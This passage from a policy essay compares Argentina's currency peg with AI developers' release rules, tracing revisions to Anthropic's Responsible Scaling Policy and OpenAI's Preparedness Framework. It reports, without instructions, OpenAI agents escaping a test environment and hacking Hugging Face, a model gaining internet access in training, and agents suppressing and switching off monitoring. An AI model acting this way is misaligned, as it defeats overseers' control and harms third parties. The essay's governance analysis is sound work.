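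Argentina let both moments pass, partly because the policy was working. President Carlos Menem had tied his reputation to it, and voters liked it so much that the main opposition party promised in the 1999 election to keep it. The IMF's staff noted in April 1997 that a successful reform programme might allow an orderly exit, but never worked out what that would require. By August 1999 they thought leaving "would be extremely difficult, if not chaotic". Officials were also afraid to discuss leaving, because a leak could have started the run on the currency they wanted to avoid.

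In 2001 the IMF raised its total lending commitments to Argentina to 22 billion dollars to support the existing policy. In December, as people withdrew their deposits and moved money abroad, the government froze part of what remained in the banks. President Fernando de la Rúa resigned, the country defaulted on part of its debt, and in early January 2002 it gave up the fixed exchange rate.

The losses fell unevenly. Unemployment rose above 20 per cent, private consumption fell by 13 per cent in 2002, and poverty increased sharply. Wages bought much less after prices rose by 41 per cent in a year. Foreign reserves had dropped from 25 to under 15 billion dollars in 2001. People who had moved their savings into dollars abroad in time escaped the freeze and the devaluation. Early in 2002 the government converted dollar bank accounts into pesos at 1.40 per dollar and many dollar loans at 1 per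 dollar. This helped borrowers like the teacher at the expense of savers and of the taxpayers who compensated the banks. Holders of the defaulted bonds waited until 2005 for an offer of new bonds, which were worth about a third of what they were owed.

Most Argentine voters had supported the law, so no single party imposed it on the rest. But they were endorsing stable prices and a peso worth a dollar. They could not weigh the cost of leaving the peg, because the people who understood that cost best thought it too dangerous to mention.

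### Adopting a rule and having no way out

The collapse is weak evidence that Congress was wrong to adopt the law. Economists still disagreed about what caused the collapse when the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reviewed the causes. Michael Mussa, a former chief economist of the IMF, stressed weak budget control. Guillermo Calvo and colleagues put more weight on the sudden loss of foreign capital, and others blamed the fixed rate itself. If Mussa is right, a government that had saved in the good years might have been able to borrow during the recession until some of the shocks passed.

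Whether such an arrangement is sound or reckless depends on the economy. Other countries kept similar arrangements through the same period. Estonia, Lithuania and Bulgaria each did between 43 and 58 per cent of their trade with the region or country whose currency anchored their own. Hong Kong, like Argentina, did only about 15 per cent of its trade with the United States, but its total trade was more than twice its output, so a small change in prices had a large effect on its economy.

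Even in 2002, at the bottom of the crisis, Argentina's output was about 29 per cent higher than in 1990. This comparison overstates the law's success, because 1990 was a year of collapse. It also doesn't show that a looser rule would have done worse. Brazil ended very high inflation in 1994 with a more flexible link to the dollar, and gave it up in January 1999 without a default or a deep recession. Argentina's policymakers could learn from Brazil's experience by the autumn of 1999, though not in 1991.

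The evidence about the lack of an exit is stronger. Whichever cause mattered most, Argentina had no agreed test of whether the law was still doing more good than harm, and the law became more expensive to abandon each year. The evaluators recommend that the IMF adopt "stop-loss rules" when it lends in a crisis, which are criteria set at the outset for judging whether a strategy is working and when to change it. Congress could have applied the same idea to the law, perhaps by requiring a public review once inflation had stayed below 5 per cent for two years, a condition met at the end of 1995.

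If the government had announced such a review in 1991, people who expected the fixed rate to end might have trusted the peso less, and inflation might have fallen more slowly. Savers had good reason to doubt a government that had broken its word so often, and a law with an easy exit might not have convinced them. But that distrust was greatest in the first two or three years. By 1996 the peso had survived a banking panic that spread from Mexico, and lenders charged almost nothing extra to hold it. A review then would have put far less of the original benefit at risk than one in 1991, and the teacher would have had a smaller dollar debt.

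## How AI developers wrote and revised their release rules

Companies that publish rules about dangerous AI models have usually kept the power to rewrite them, whereas Argentina's Congress included no orderly way out of the convertibility law. An AI release rule sets out when a developer will train a model, use it inside the company or release it to the public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such rule in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions. In the fifth, version 3.0 of 24 February 2026, it withdrew the central promise of the first.

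### If a model can do this, we will do that

Anthropic built the policy from if-then commitments. If a model gained a certain dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the company would adopt stricter safeguards. These had to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it couldn't yet tell what models several generations away would need.

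Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated the strict promise behind the levels. The company would not train or deploy a model capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level. If the safeguards fell behind, it would have to pause.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had wanted this promise to make its staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, and so finish them faster. That is close to self-binding in Elster's sense, with commercial pressure in place of the Sirens. The company also hoped that rivals would publish similar rules, in what it called a "race to the top". This second aim is strategic, like that of Alice's contract with Bob. Anthropic expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, and hoped that by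 the time they were needed, the evidence of danger would have persuaded governments to help.

Recruitment is part of the race to the top. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that when someone joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Amodei reports that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

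From the start, Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors. Anthropic had to publish each change but didn't need approval from anyone outside the company.

### Small revisions before the large one

After a year, Anthropic checked how well it had kept its own rule and listed the lapses on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for revealing what a model can do, and in one field the tests had not been designed to provide the safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way of tracking compliance.

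Version 2.0, of October 2024, was more flexible. Anthropic no longer named its tests in advance, and instead required itself to make a case that a model was far enough from each danger threshold. It also raised the longest interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It made these changes because its best tests changed so often that a list fixed in advance soon became outdated, and because the three-month deadline made staff hurry. But the new version also left more of the decision to the people applying it, as happens whenever lawmakers replace what Kaplow calls a rule with a standard.

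In March 2025 Anthropic gave up a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May, the month it first activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of outside users tricking a model into helping them, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. That may be right, but the company still loosened a requirement at about the time it first had to meet it.

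A footnote in the second generation of the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. To do so, Anthropic had to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. By the end of 2024, the promise made in 2023 was therefore no longer entirely unconditional.

### What version 3.0 removed

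On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the entire policy that contained the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's earlier commitment to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It also stopped listing the safeguards that future, more capable models would need, because Anthropic had found such lists "overly rigid", though it kept the ASL-3 protections for existing models. In place of the earlier commitment, the policy sets out the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors and a separate set it thinks the whole industry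 should take. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is largest for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. It recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that using or stealing it would not make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It promises to run ambitious security research projects, keep complete records of its important development work, check the model's behaviour systematically and improve its attempts to break its own safeguards. A company could do all of this and still have a model that a hostile state could steal.

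Three new practices accompany these plans. The first is a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says it will grade itself against but does not treat as hard commitments. It may change the goals, but says it will try not to make one easier just because it is failing to reach it. In February 2026, it set out to build a method of finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical safeguards that would match all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It set a deadline of January 2027 and claimed only "moderate confidence". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached the goal on 6 October, based on its own comparison.

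The company also publishes a risk report every three to six months. In it, the company must describe the dangers it has considered, present the evidence about its models and safeguards, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether the case is good enough. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already make the world about as dangerous, the board and the Trust must also approve.

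Anthropic must have outside experts review one of these reports if it covers models Anthropic calls "highly capable" (those able to speed up research dramatically) and the public version leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. It receives a nearly complete copy, and Anthropic asks it to publish its comments within 30 days.

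The promise to delay survives only in an appendix about competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Safety measures at least as good as theirs overall | Yes, until it catches up with them |
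| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

No row covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that situation Anthropic still promises to carry out its own plans and publish its risk reports, but it doesn't promise to wait.

### Why a lone pause might not help

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger to the public depends on all developers together. Suppose three companies are building powerful models. The most careful one adds 1 point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and the other two add 3 points each, for a total of 7. If the careful company pauses, it removes its 1 point, but its customers and some of its researchers may move to the other two, whose models then improve faster and spread further. The pause slightly increases the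 total risk, to 7.2, if the other two now add 3.6 points each, but reduces it to 6.6 if they add only 3.3 each.

The argument therefore depends on how rivals would respond, which is hard to measure. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that such a situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It added that a company that falls behind can do less safety research and has less influence on others. Both claims are plausible, but Anthropic earns more if it continues developing AI.

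Each of the three companies can also use the same argument. If they all expect the others to continue, none of them pauses and the risk stays at 7, though all three would be safer if they stopped together. The two political parties had the same kind of problem with censorship. A developer can try to solve it by promising to be careful if the others are, and Anthropic's second row is a promise of this kind. The word "every" weakens it, because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise.

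The safeguards raise a similar difficulty. RAND, an American research organisation, has described a security standard that could stop the most important operations of the most capable states. It called the standard "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. A company that promised to meet this standard before going any further would in effect have promised to halt. Anthropic says it could have avoided this problem by defining its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose.

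### Why a costly trigger may never go off

A promise to pause can also discourage a company from admitting that the condition for pausing has been met. Suppose a company expects to lose 100 if it treats a dangerous model as safe. If declaring the model dangerous only obliges it to add safeguards costing 5, it should make the declaration once it thinks the chance of danger is above 5 per cent. If the declaration obliges it to stop work at a cost of 60, it will wait until the chance is above 60 per cent. When the chance is between 5 and 60 per cent, the company therefore adds safeguards under the milder rule but does nothing under the stricter one.

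Thresholds were much less clear than Anthropic had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that they were harmless. But the tests didn't show that the models were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, though more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It called the result a "zone of ambiguity".

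The company says that it put the safeguards in place even in unclear cases, and that ASL-3 came at a reasonable cost. That fits the argument, since the company could bear the cost of precaution, but it gives little indication of what the company would have done in an equally unclear case where precaution meant stopping.

The problem is worst when the company that makes the declaration also bears the burdens that follow from it. An outside body with access to the evidence would have less reason to delay it. Anthropic responded by reducing those burdens, and in version 3.0 it suggested that independent bodies should eventually judge such arguments for the whole industry.

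Anthropic also admitted that its earlier policy had persuaded fewer people than it hoped. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union began to require companies to publish such documents. But the American federal government had shifted its priorities towards competitiveness and growth. Because the evidence was too uncertain to convince others and the requirements were too hard to meet alone, Anthropic preferred to change the policy before reaching its higher levels.

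### People who had relied on the promise

Many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanks the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its earlier promises, but argues that people had relied on them, sometimes when making important decisions, and that the reversal makes it harder for developers and governments to trust each other later. He thinks that taking back a promise does harm even when it was never a hard commitment and there is a good reason to take it back.

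He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for the change. Karnofsky holds that promising specific actions in advance was a mistake and that aspirational goals are better. His view is reasonable as guidance for writing the next policy, but it doesn't determine what the company owed to people who had acted on the last one, just as Alice's second thoughts don't determine what she owes Bob after he has helped her.

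Anthropic can reply that it had always described the policy as a living document and that its board followed the agreed procedure. This answers only a complaint about procedure. Someone who read in 2023 that Anthropic would not train dangerous models without adequate safeguards could expect it to revise its tests and definitions, but had much less reason to expect it to use the same procedure to remove the promise itself.

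In his second post on version 3.0, Mowshowitz judges the new text on its own terms and concludes that it is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can rewrite it at any time and decides for itself what counts as a strong argument, so readers mainly have to trust the company. He thinks the most important parts are the regular risk reports, the roadmap and the requirement for top-level approval before large advances. He slightly overstates the case in saying that nothing in the document is a commitment, since Anthropic promises to delay in two of the three situations in the appendix. But he is right that it can withdraw those promises as it withdrew the first.

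The research organisation GovAI was more favourable. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the roadmap and the risk reports because they give the public more information, though they still depend mostly on what the company reports about itself. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules without adding anything in return. Amodei's account of recruitment gives some reason for this worry, because a practice that spreads when candidates praise it may also fade once its best-known supporter gives it up.

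GovAI's preference for honesty is hard to fault if the old promise was certain to fail, but the main source for that prediction is Anthropic, which wrote the promise partly to make itself do things it would later find inconvenient. If a company may drop a commitment as soon as it expects not to keep it, the commitment can't make the company do anything it is no longer willing to do.

### Other developers' clauses about rivals

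Anthropic's competitors had already tied their safeguards to each other's conduct. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

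Google DeepMind was less specific. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause keeps the safeguards in force until the company has taken certain steps to relax them, so readers can check whether it took at least the public ones. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic does not start by promising to meet the industry-wide standard, and the required steps apply when it decides to go ahead. If its reasons depend on what rivals are doing, it must compare itself with them in the risk report, describe its efforts to warn the public, and get the approval of its board and the Trust. All three developers judge for themselves what their rivals are doing.

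### A threshold reworded and then reached

Anthropic published four more versions between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, it stated that it remained free to pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Before version 3.4, of 8 July, all staff with ordinary clearance were guaranteed access to the complete risk reports. The new version guaranteed it to at least 200 employees, and the company cited growing staff numbers and very sensitive information as its reasons.

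The threshold for automated AI research changed twice. In February it applied to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), it was met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if progress had doubled compared with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly a large part of the reason.

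Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of improvement into one, and yearly improvements multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, which together make a ninefold improvement. At double that rate, one year would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added a second comparison to the threshold. Progress must now also be twice as fast as it was in the fastest extended period the company has seen without significant help from AI. Suppose that period brought ninefold improvement a year, and that without AI's help progress would since have slowed to threefold. If AI keeps it at ninefold, each year brings what would otherwise have taken two (3 × 3 = 9), which would satisfy the comparison in version 3.1. Version 3.4 would require 81-fold improvement a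 year (9 × 9). The company explained that when AI only offsets a slowdown, progress might simply continue at a steady pace, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement.

The reasoning is coherent, but the revision made the threshold harder to reach just when the company was getting close to it. Its August risk report covered models as of 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect, and put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to a private version of the report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*,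 reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. But Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes one METR researcher, Ajeya Cotra, as saying it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed it.

Readers outside the company could not check this properly, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's review and used that right extensively in the wider assessment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to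 go faster.

On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. On 9 November, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research. Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

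Under the 2023 promise, a company whose safeguards were not ready at this point would have had to stop. Under version 3.4, which was still current two days after the filing, reaching the threshold puts Anthropic's plans for security, record-keeping and testing into effect and requires outside review of any risk report with important omissions. Anthropic must delay only if it has a clear lead, or if every relevant competitor is demonstrably careful and Anthropic is not yet as careful.

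The declaration fits the argument that companies admit more when an admission has milder consequences, but one case can't establish it. Anthropic also had reasons to be frank that had nothing to do with the wording of its policy. METR had published its findings five days earlier, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out.

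Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. At the end of November Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, the kind of voluntary delay that version 3.1 had expressly allowed. By 15 January 2027 the company also plans to publish a framework on how fast AI development should go, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

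## Whether AI release rules meet the conditions

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI reached a point its release rule had described in advance. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. In July other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. By mid-November OpenAI had twice paused important training, had held back a finished model, and was facing a lawsuit from the state of California. These events are the best evidence so far on whether release rules meet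 the seven conditions for rational precommitment.

### Pressure to launch

A release rule makes sense only if a developer would otherwise err in a predictable direction. Anthropic comes close to saying this about itself in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), where it explains that it publishes safety goals partly because safety work can conflict with its immediate competitive and commercial priorities.

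It is harder to show that this pressure has changed particular decisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since it released GPT-4. Commercial pressure would explain that, but so would better automated tests, which OpenAI introduced at about the same time. OpenAI introduced them because it was releasing models more often, so the two explanations partly overlap.

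Monitoring is a clearer case. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), before the Hugging Face break-in the company did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools, but concentrated on those it considered most dangerous. It now estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing costs of the monitored work. A company in a race has an obvious reason to save that money, though a company with no rivals might also skip monitoring on runs it thought safe.

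California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the break-in resulted from a company culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same problem. If that is right, OpenAI is less likely to be unusually careless, and it is more likely that the whole industry is under the same pressure.

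The first condition is met. The direction of the pressure is about as certain as anything in this subject, but nobody has measured its strength, and there is little evidence that it changed any single decision.

### Written early, finished late

OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, long before any of its models came near the highest levels. That was a good time for the company to bind itself, for the same reason that peacetime was a good time for the king to give up seizing money.

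The April version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed safeguards for models at the "High" level but left the hardest part, the safeguards for "Critical" models, for later. It said mainly that OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards needed, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before the update was made. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August, eleven days after the announcement about Astra, that the rewriting was under way. OpenAI was therefore deciding what a Critical model required while it had one it wanted to sell. Anthropic had done much the same by leaving its higher safety levels undefined in 2023 and dropping them in 2026.

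The Hugging Face break-in also created pressure for stricter rules. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access. People who have just had a fright can write rules that are too strict, as the father did when he signed away the family house. But here the fright countered commercial pressure, as the memory of hyperinflation curbed the temptation to print money in Argentina. OpenAI may have written better rules in August 2026 than it would have without the scare.

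Developers were thinking fairly clearly when they chose the triggers, but they left most of the obligations to be written under pressure. This conclusion is firm for OpenAI, because its own documents show it.

### Incidents before any release

The third condition compares the harm a rule prevents with its rigidity cost. A rule that misses the main dangers prevents little harm, so whether the developers' rules meet this condition depends partly on whether they covered what went wrong in 2026.

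Three security incidents happened during testing, training and internal use, and none involved a release. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left the isolated environment meant to contain them. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in a network setting and got limited access to the internet. In October, according to California's complaint, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

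OpenAI's framework applies mainly to deployments, including those of important agents that only its own staff use. The company can also examine a model during development if it thinks the model may already be dangerous. At the High level for cyberattacks, OpenAI must have safeguards against a misbehaving model before deploying it internally on a large scale. It is unclear whether a laboratory test counts as deployment.

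Testing also needs its own safeguards. OpenAI's framework calls for testing versions of a model that almost never refuse on safety grounds, to find out how much a dangerous user could get from it. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed its product safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the kind of test OpenAI used to decide whether customers needed protecting lacked safeguards that its products had.

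This was not an unforeseen contingency in the strict sense. OpenAI had warned in its April 2025 framework that models able to get around sandboxes or monitoring could undermine its ability to track every other risk, and had listed the undermining of safeguards as a subject for further research. Bonta alleges that the company also ignored or missed signs before July that agents were escaping. OpenAI had imagined the danger but expected it elsewhere or later, much as the Philippine bank may have thought of house fires and left them out of the contract.

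The framework also set a high threshold for harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A break-in at one company falls far below that threshold, but such an event might come before a catastrophe.

Anthropic's policy has a different gap. GovAI noted that the February 2026 version dropped cyber operations without explanation. Earlier versions had listed them only as something to watch. The policy covers sabotage by AI systems inside a developer, but only if it would substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days if it decides that the model poses much greater risks than any it has already analysed. A model no more dangerous than its predecessors could escape from a test without triggering that duty.

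Strict rules can also do harm. If OpenAI had stopped all work on Astra on 7 August, customers might have been left using its earlier, less trustworthy model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for longer. In one of its tests, OpenAI planted tempting targets near a difficult hacking task to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing the task. Sol tried to reach them in 56 per cent of tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect when they are being tested.

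A developer and the public will weigh these costs differently. Suppose a pause costs a developer 50 million dollars, and one pause in twenty prevents an incident. Pausing is worthwhile for the public if the average incident would do more than a billion dollars of harm. If the developer would have to pay only a tenth of that harm, it will see no reason to pause unless the harm exceeds ten billion. When the harm is between one and ten billion, a rule that makes the developer pause is better for the public than leaving the decision to the developer.

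Nobody knows the real figures, but the pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, which suggests that narrow halts do much less harm than a serious accident would. The third condition is therefore probably met for such halts. This conclusion is tentative and doesn't extend to a rule that stops a company for years. It is much clearer that the existing rules targeted the wrong stage.

### Required or chosen

A rule is worth little if nobody follows it under pressure, so OpenAI's decisions to stop are important evidence. The table lists each decision and the reason the company gave.

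| When | What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Runs in its research clusters in which a model could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | The break-in | No |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Astra might be at the Critical level | Yes, and possibly more |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the newest models meant for release | To harden the training environment and extend monitoring | Not expressly |
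| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | To gather evidence that its safeguards worked | Arguably |
| 11 days, after the incident of 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model had got around the network controls | No |
| Autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More time to meet "our safety standards" | Unclear |

The length of the September pause comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The framework clearly required only one of the six. The only response its main text gives to evidence that safeguards are failing is to check the evidence and review the safeguards. OpenAI did far more than that after July and again in September.

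Even the August decision about Astra is hard to classify. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. But the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model, and OpenAI paused only the Astra work that didn't meet its new controls. It could say that it hadn't ruled out that Astra was Critical but hadn't yet found that it was. On 1 September, four days after restarting its largest run, OpenAI announced that it had found Astra to be Critical.

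OpenAI could also say that it had met the condition for continuing. Under the framework, the halt ends once the company has *specified* adequate safeguards, and it had listed new controls on 7 August. On this reading, a company can end the halt by writing a document. A separate passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. A 2025 post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally did not state how sure the company had to be that the safeguards worked.

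If the framework did require the August slowdown, a release rule has affected an important decision about a valuable model. That would be evidence for precommitment, since nobody made OpenAI announce that Astra might be Critical. But the precommitment would be weak, because the company decides when the rule applies, how much work must stop and when it may start again.

If OpenAI chose to stop, discretion worked better than its critics expected, because the company stopped more work, and more often, than the rule required. But outsiders can't count on it to do so again. The victim of the July incident was another company, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet, and the August decisions followed within weeks. The September pause is better evidence of good judgment, because the incident happened in OpenAI's own training environment and the company disclosed it, though it was still under heavy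 scrutiny. We can't tell from these cases what OpenAI would do about a problem outsiders didn't know about, at a time of less scrutiny, when a rival was about to launch.

Anthropic's six-week delay is weak evidence for the same reason. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any safety incident. The delay deserves credit, but Anthropic could have decided otherwise without breaking any promise.

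AI release rules only partly meet the fourth condition. Developers can clearly withstand pauses of a few weeks, although OpenAI says its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays". Whether a rule would hold when a company is strongly tempted to break it is still unknown, because the one rule that applied gave the company so much discretion. This assessment could change if OpenAI published the records of its August decision.

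### Who can make an exception

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The advisory group also decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said the group would try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that staff now review a model's safety before it moves to each new stage, and that their conclusions "may be reviewed" with the group. If "may" means that this step is optional, the new arrangement is weaker than the 2025 one, under which the group received a report on every covered model before deployment.

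All of these people work for OpenAI or sit on its foundation's board. OpenAI's leaders face the competitive pressure directly, unlike the drinker's friend, who was sober. The board committee is further from that pressure and could be a real check. When the company restarted its large run in August, its announcement mentioned new safety requirements but didn't mention any outsider who had confirmed that the run met them.

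Insiders also make the decisions at Anthropic, but it has added more checks than OpenAI has. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review, and staff can anonymously report breaches to someone other than the official in charge of the policy. Once a year an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. It does not assess whether the decisions were good, so a company could launch recklessly and still pass if it followed the procedures.

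Exceptions can grow over time, as Anthropic's did. In 2023, as GovAI points out, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later it broadened the exception to the one in the footnote, which covers rivals without equivalent safeguards.

Release rules therefore have many exceptions, but most of these have no independent judge, so the rules do not meet the fifth condition. This conclusion is firm for OpenAI and a little less firm for Anthropic, because Anthropic's Trust has some power and no product to launch.

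### Employees, customers, rivals and the public

A developer's rule affects people who had no part in writing it, and they are not all in the same position.

Employees have the least to complain about. A pause may delay a researcher's project by weeks, but she took the job knowing that such rules existed, and she can leave. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results, with limits for highly sensitive information. The condition is met for employees as long as these protections work in practice.

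Customers did not agree to the rule either, and some are worse off because of it. OpenAI warned Astra users that its safety checks might interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems and tasks with no obvious connection to security. When software connects directly to the model, there is no way to request a review, so the task stops. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Someone trying to repair a hospital's network may therefore have to do without the best tool. They can go to another supplier, which makes the burden tolerable, at least until every supplier has the same rule.

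Rivals can ignore a company's own rule, but not a law. According to GovAI, eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and lawmakers have built on them. Jens Arup Seip's remark that politicians only ever try to bind others is relevant here, because a developer that supports a law based on what it already does gives up almost nothing, while a competitor without the same staff and procedures may find the law expensive.

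Such a law can still bind the company that supports it. Anthropic's board voted to withdraw the company's central promise, but a company can't repeal a statute. The law would be self-binding in something close to Elster's sense if it covered promises that the company might later want to drop. So far it seems to cover less than that. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union. It said that its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and the company can still abandon those on its own.

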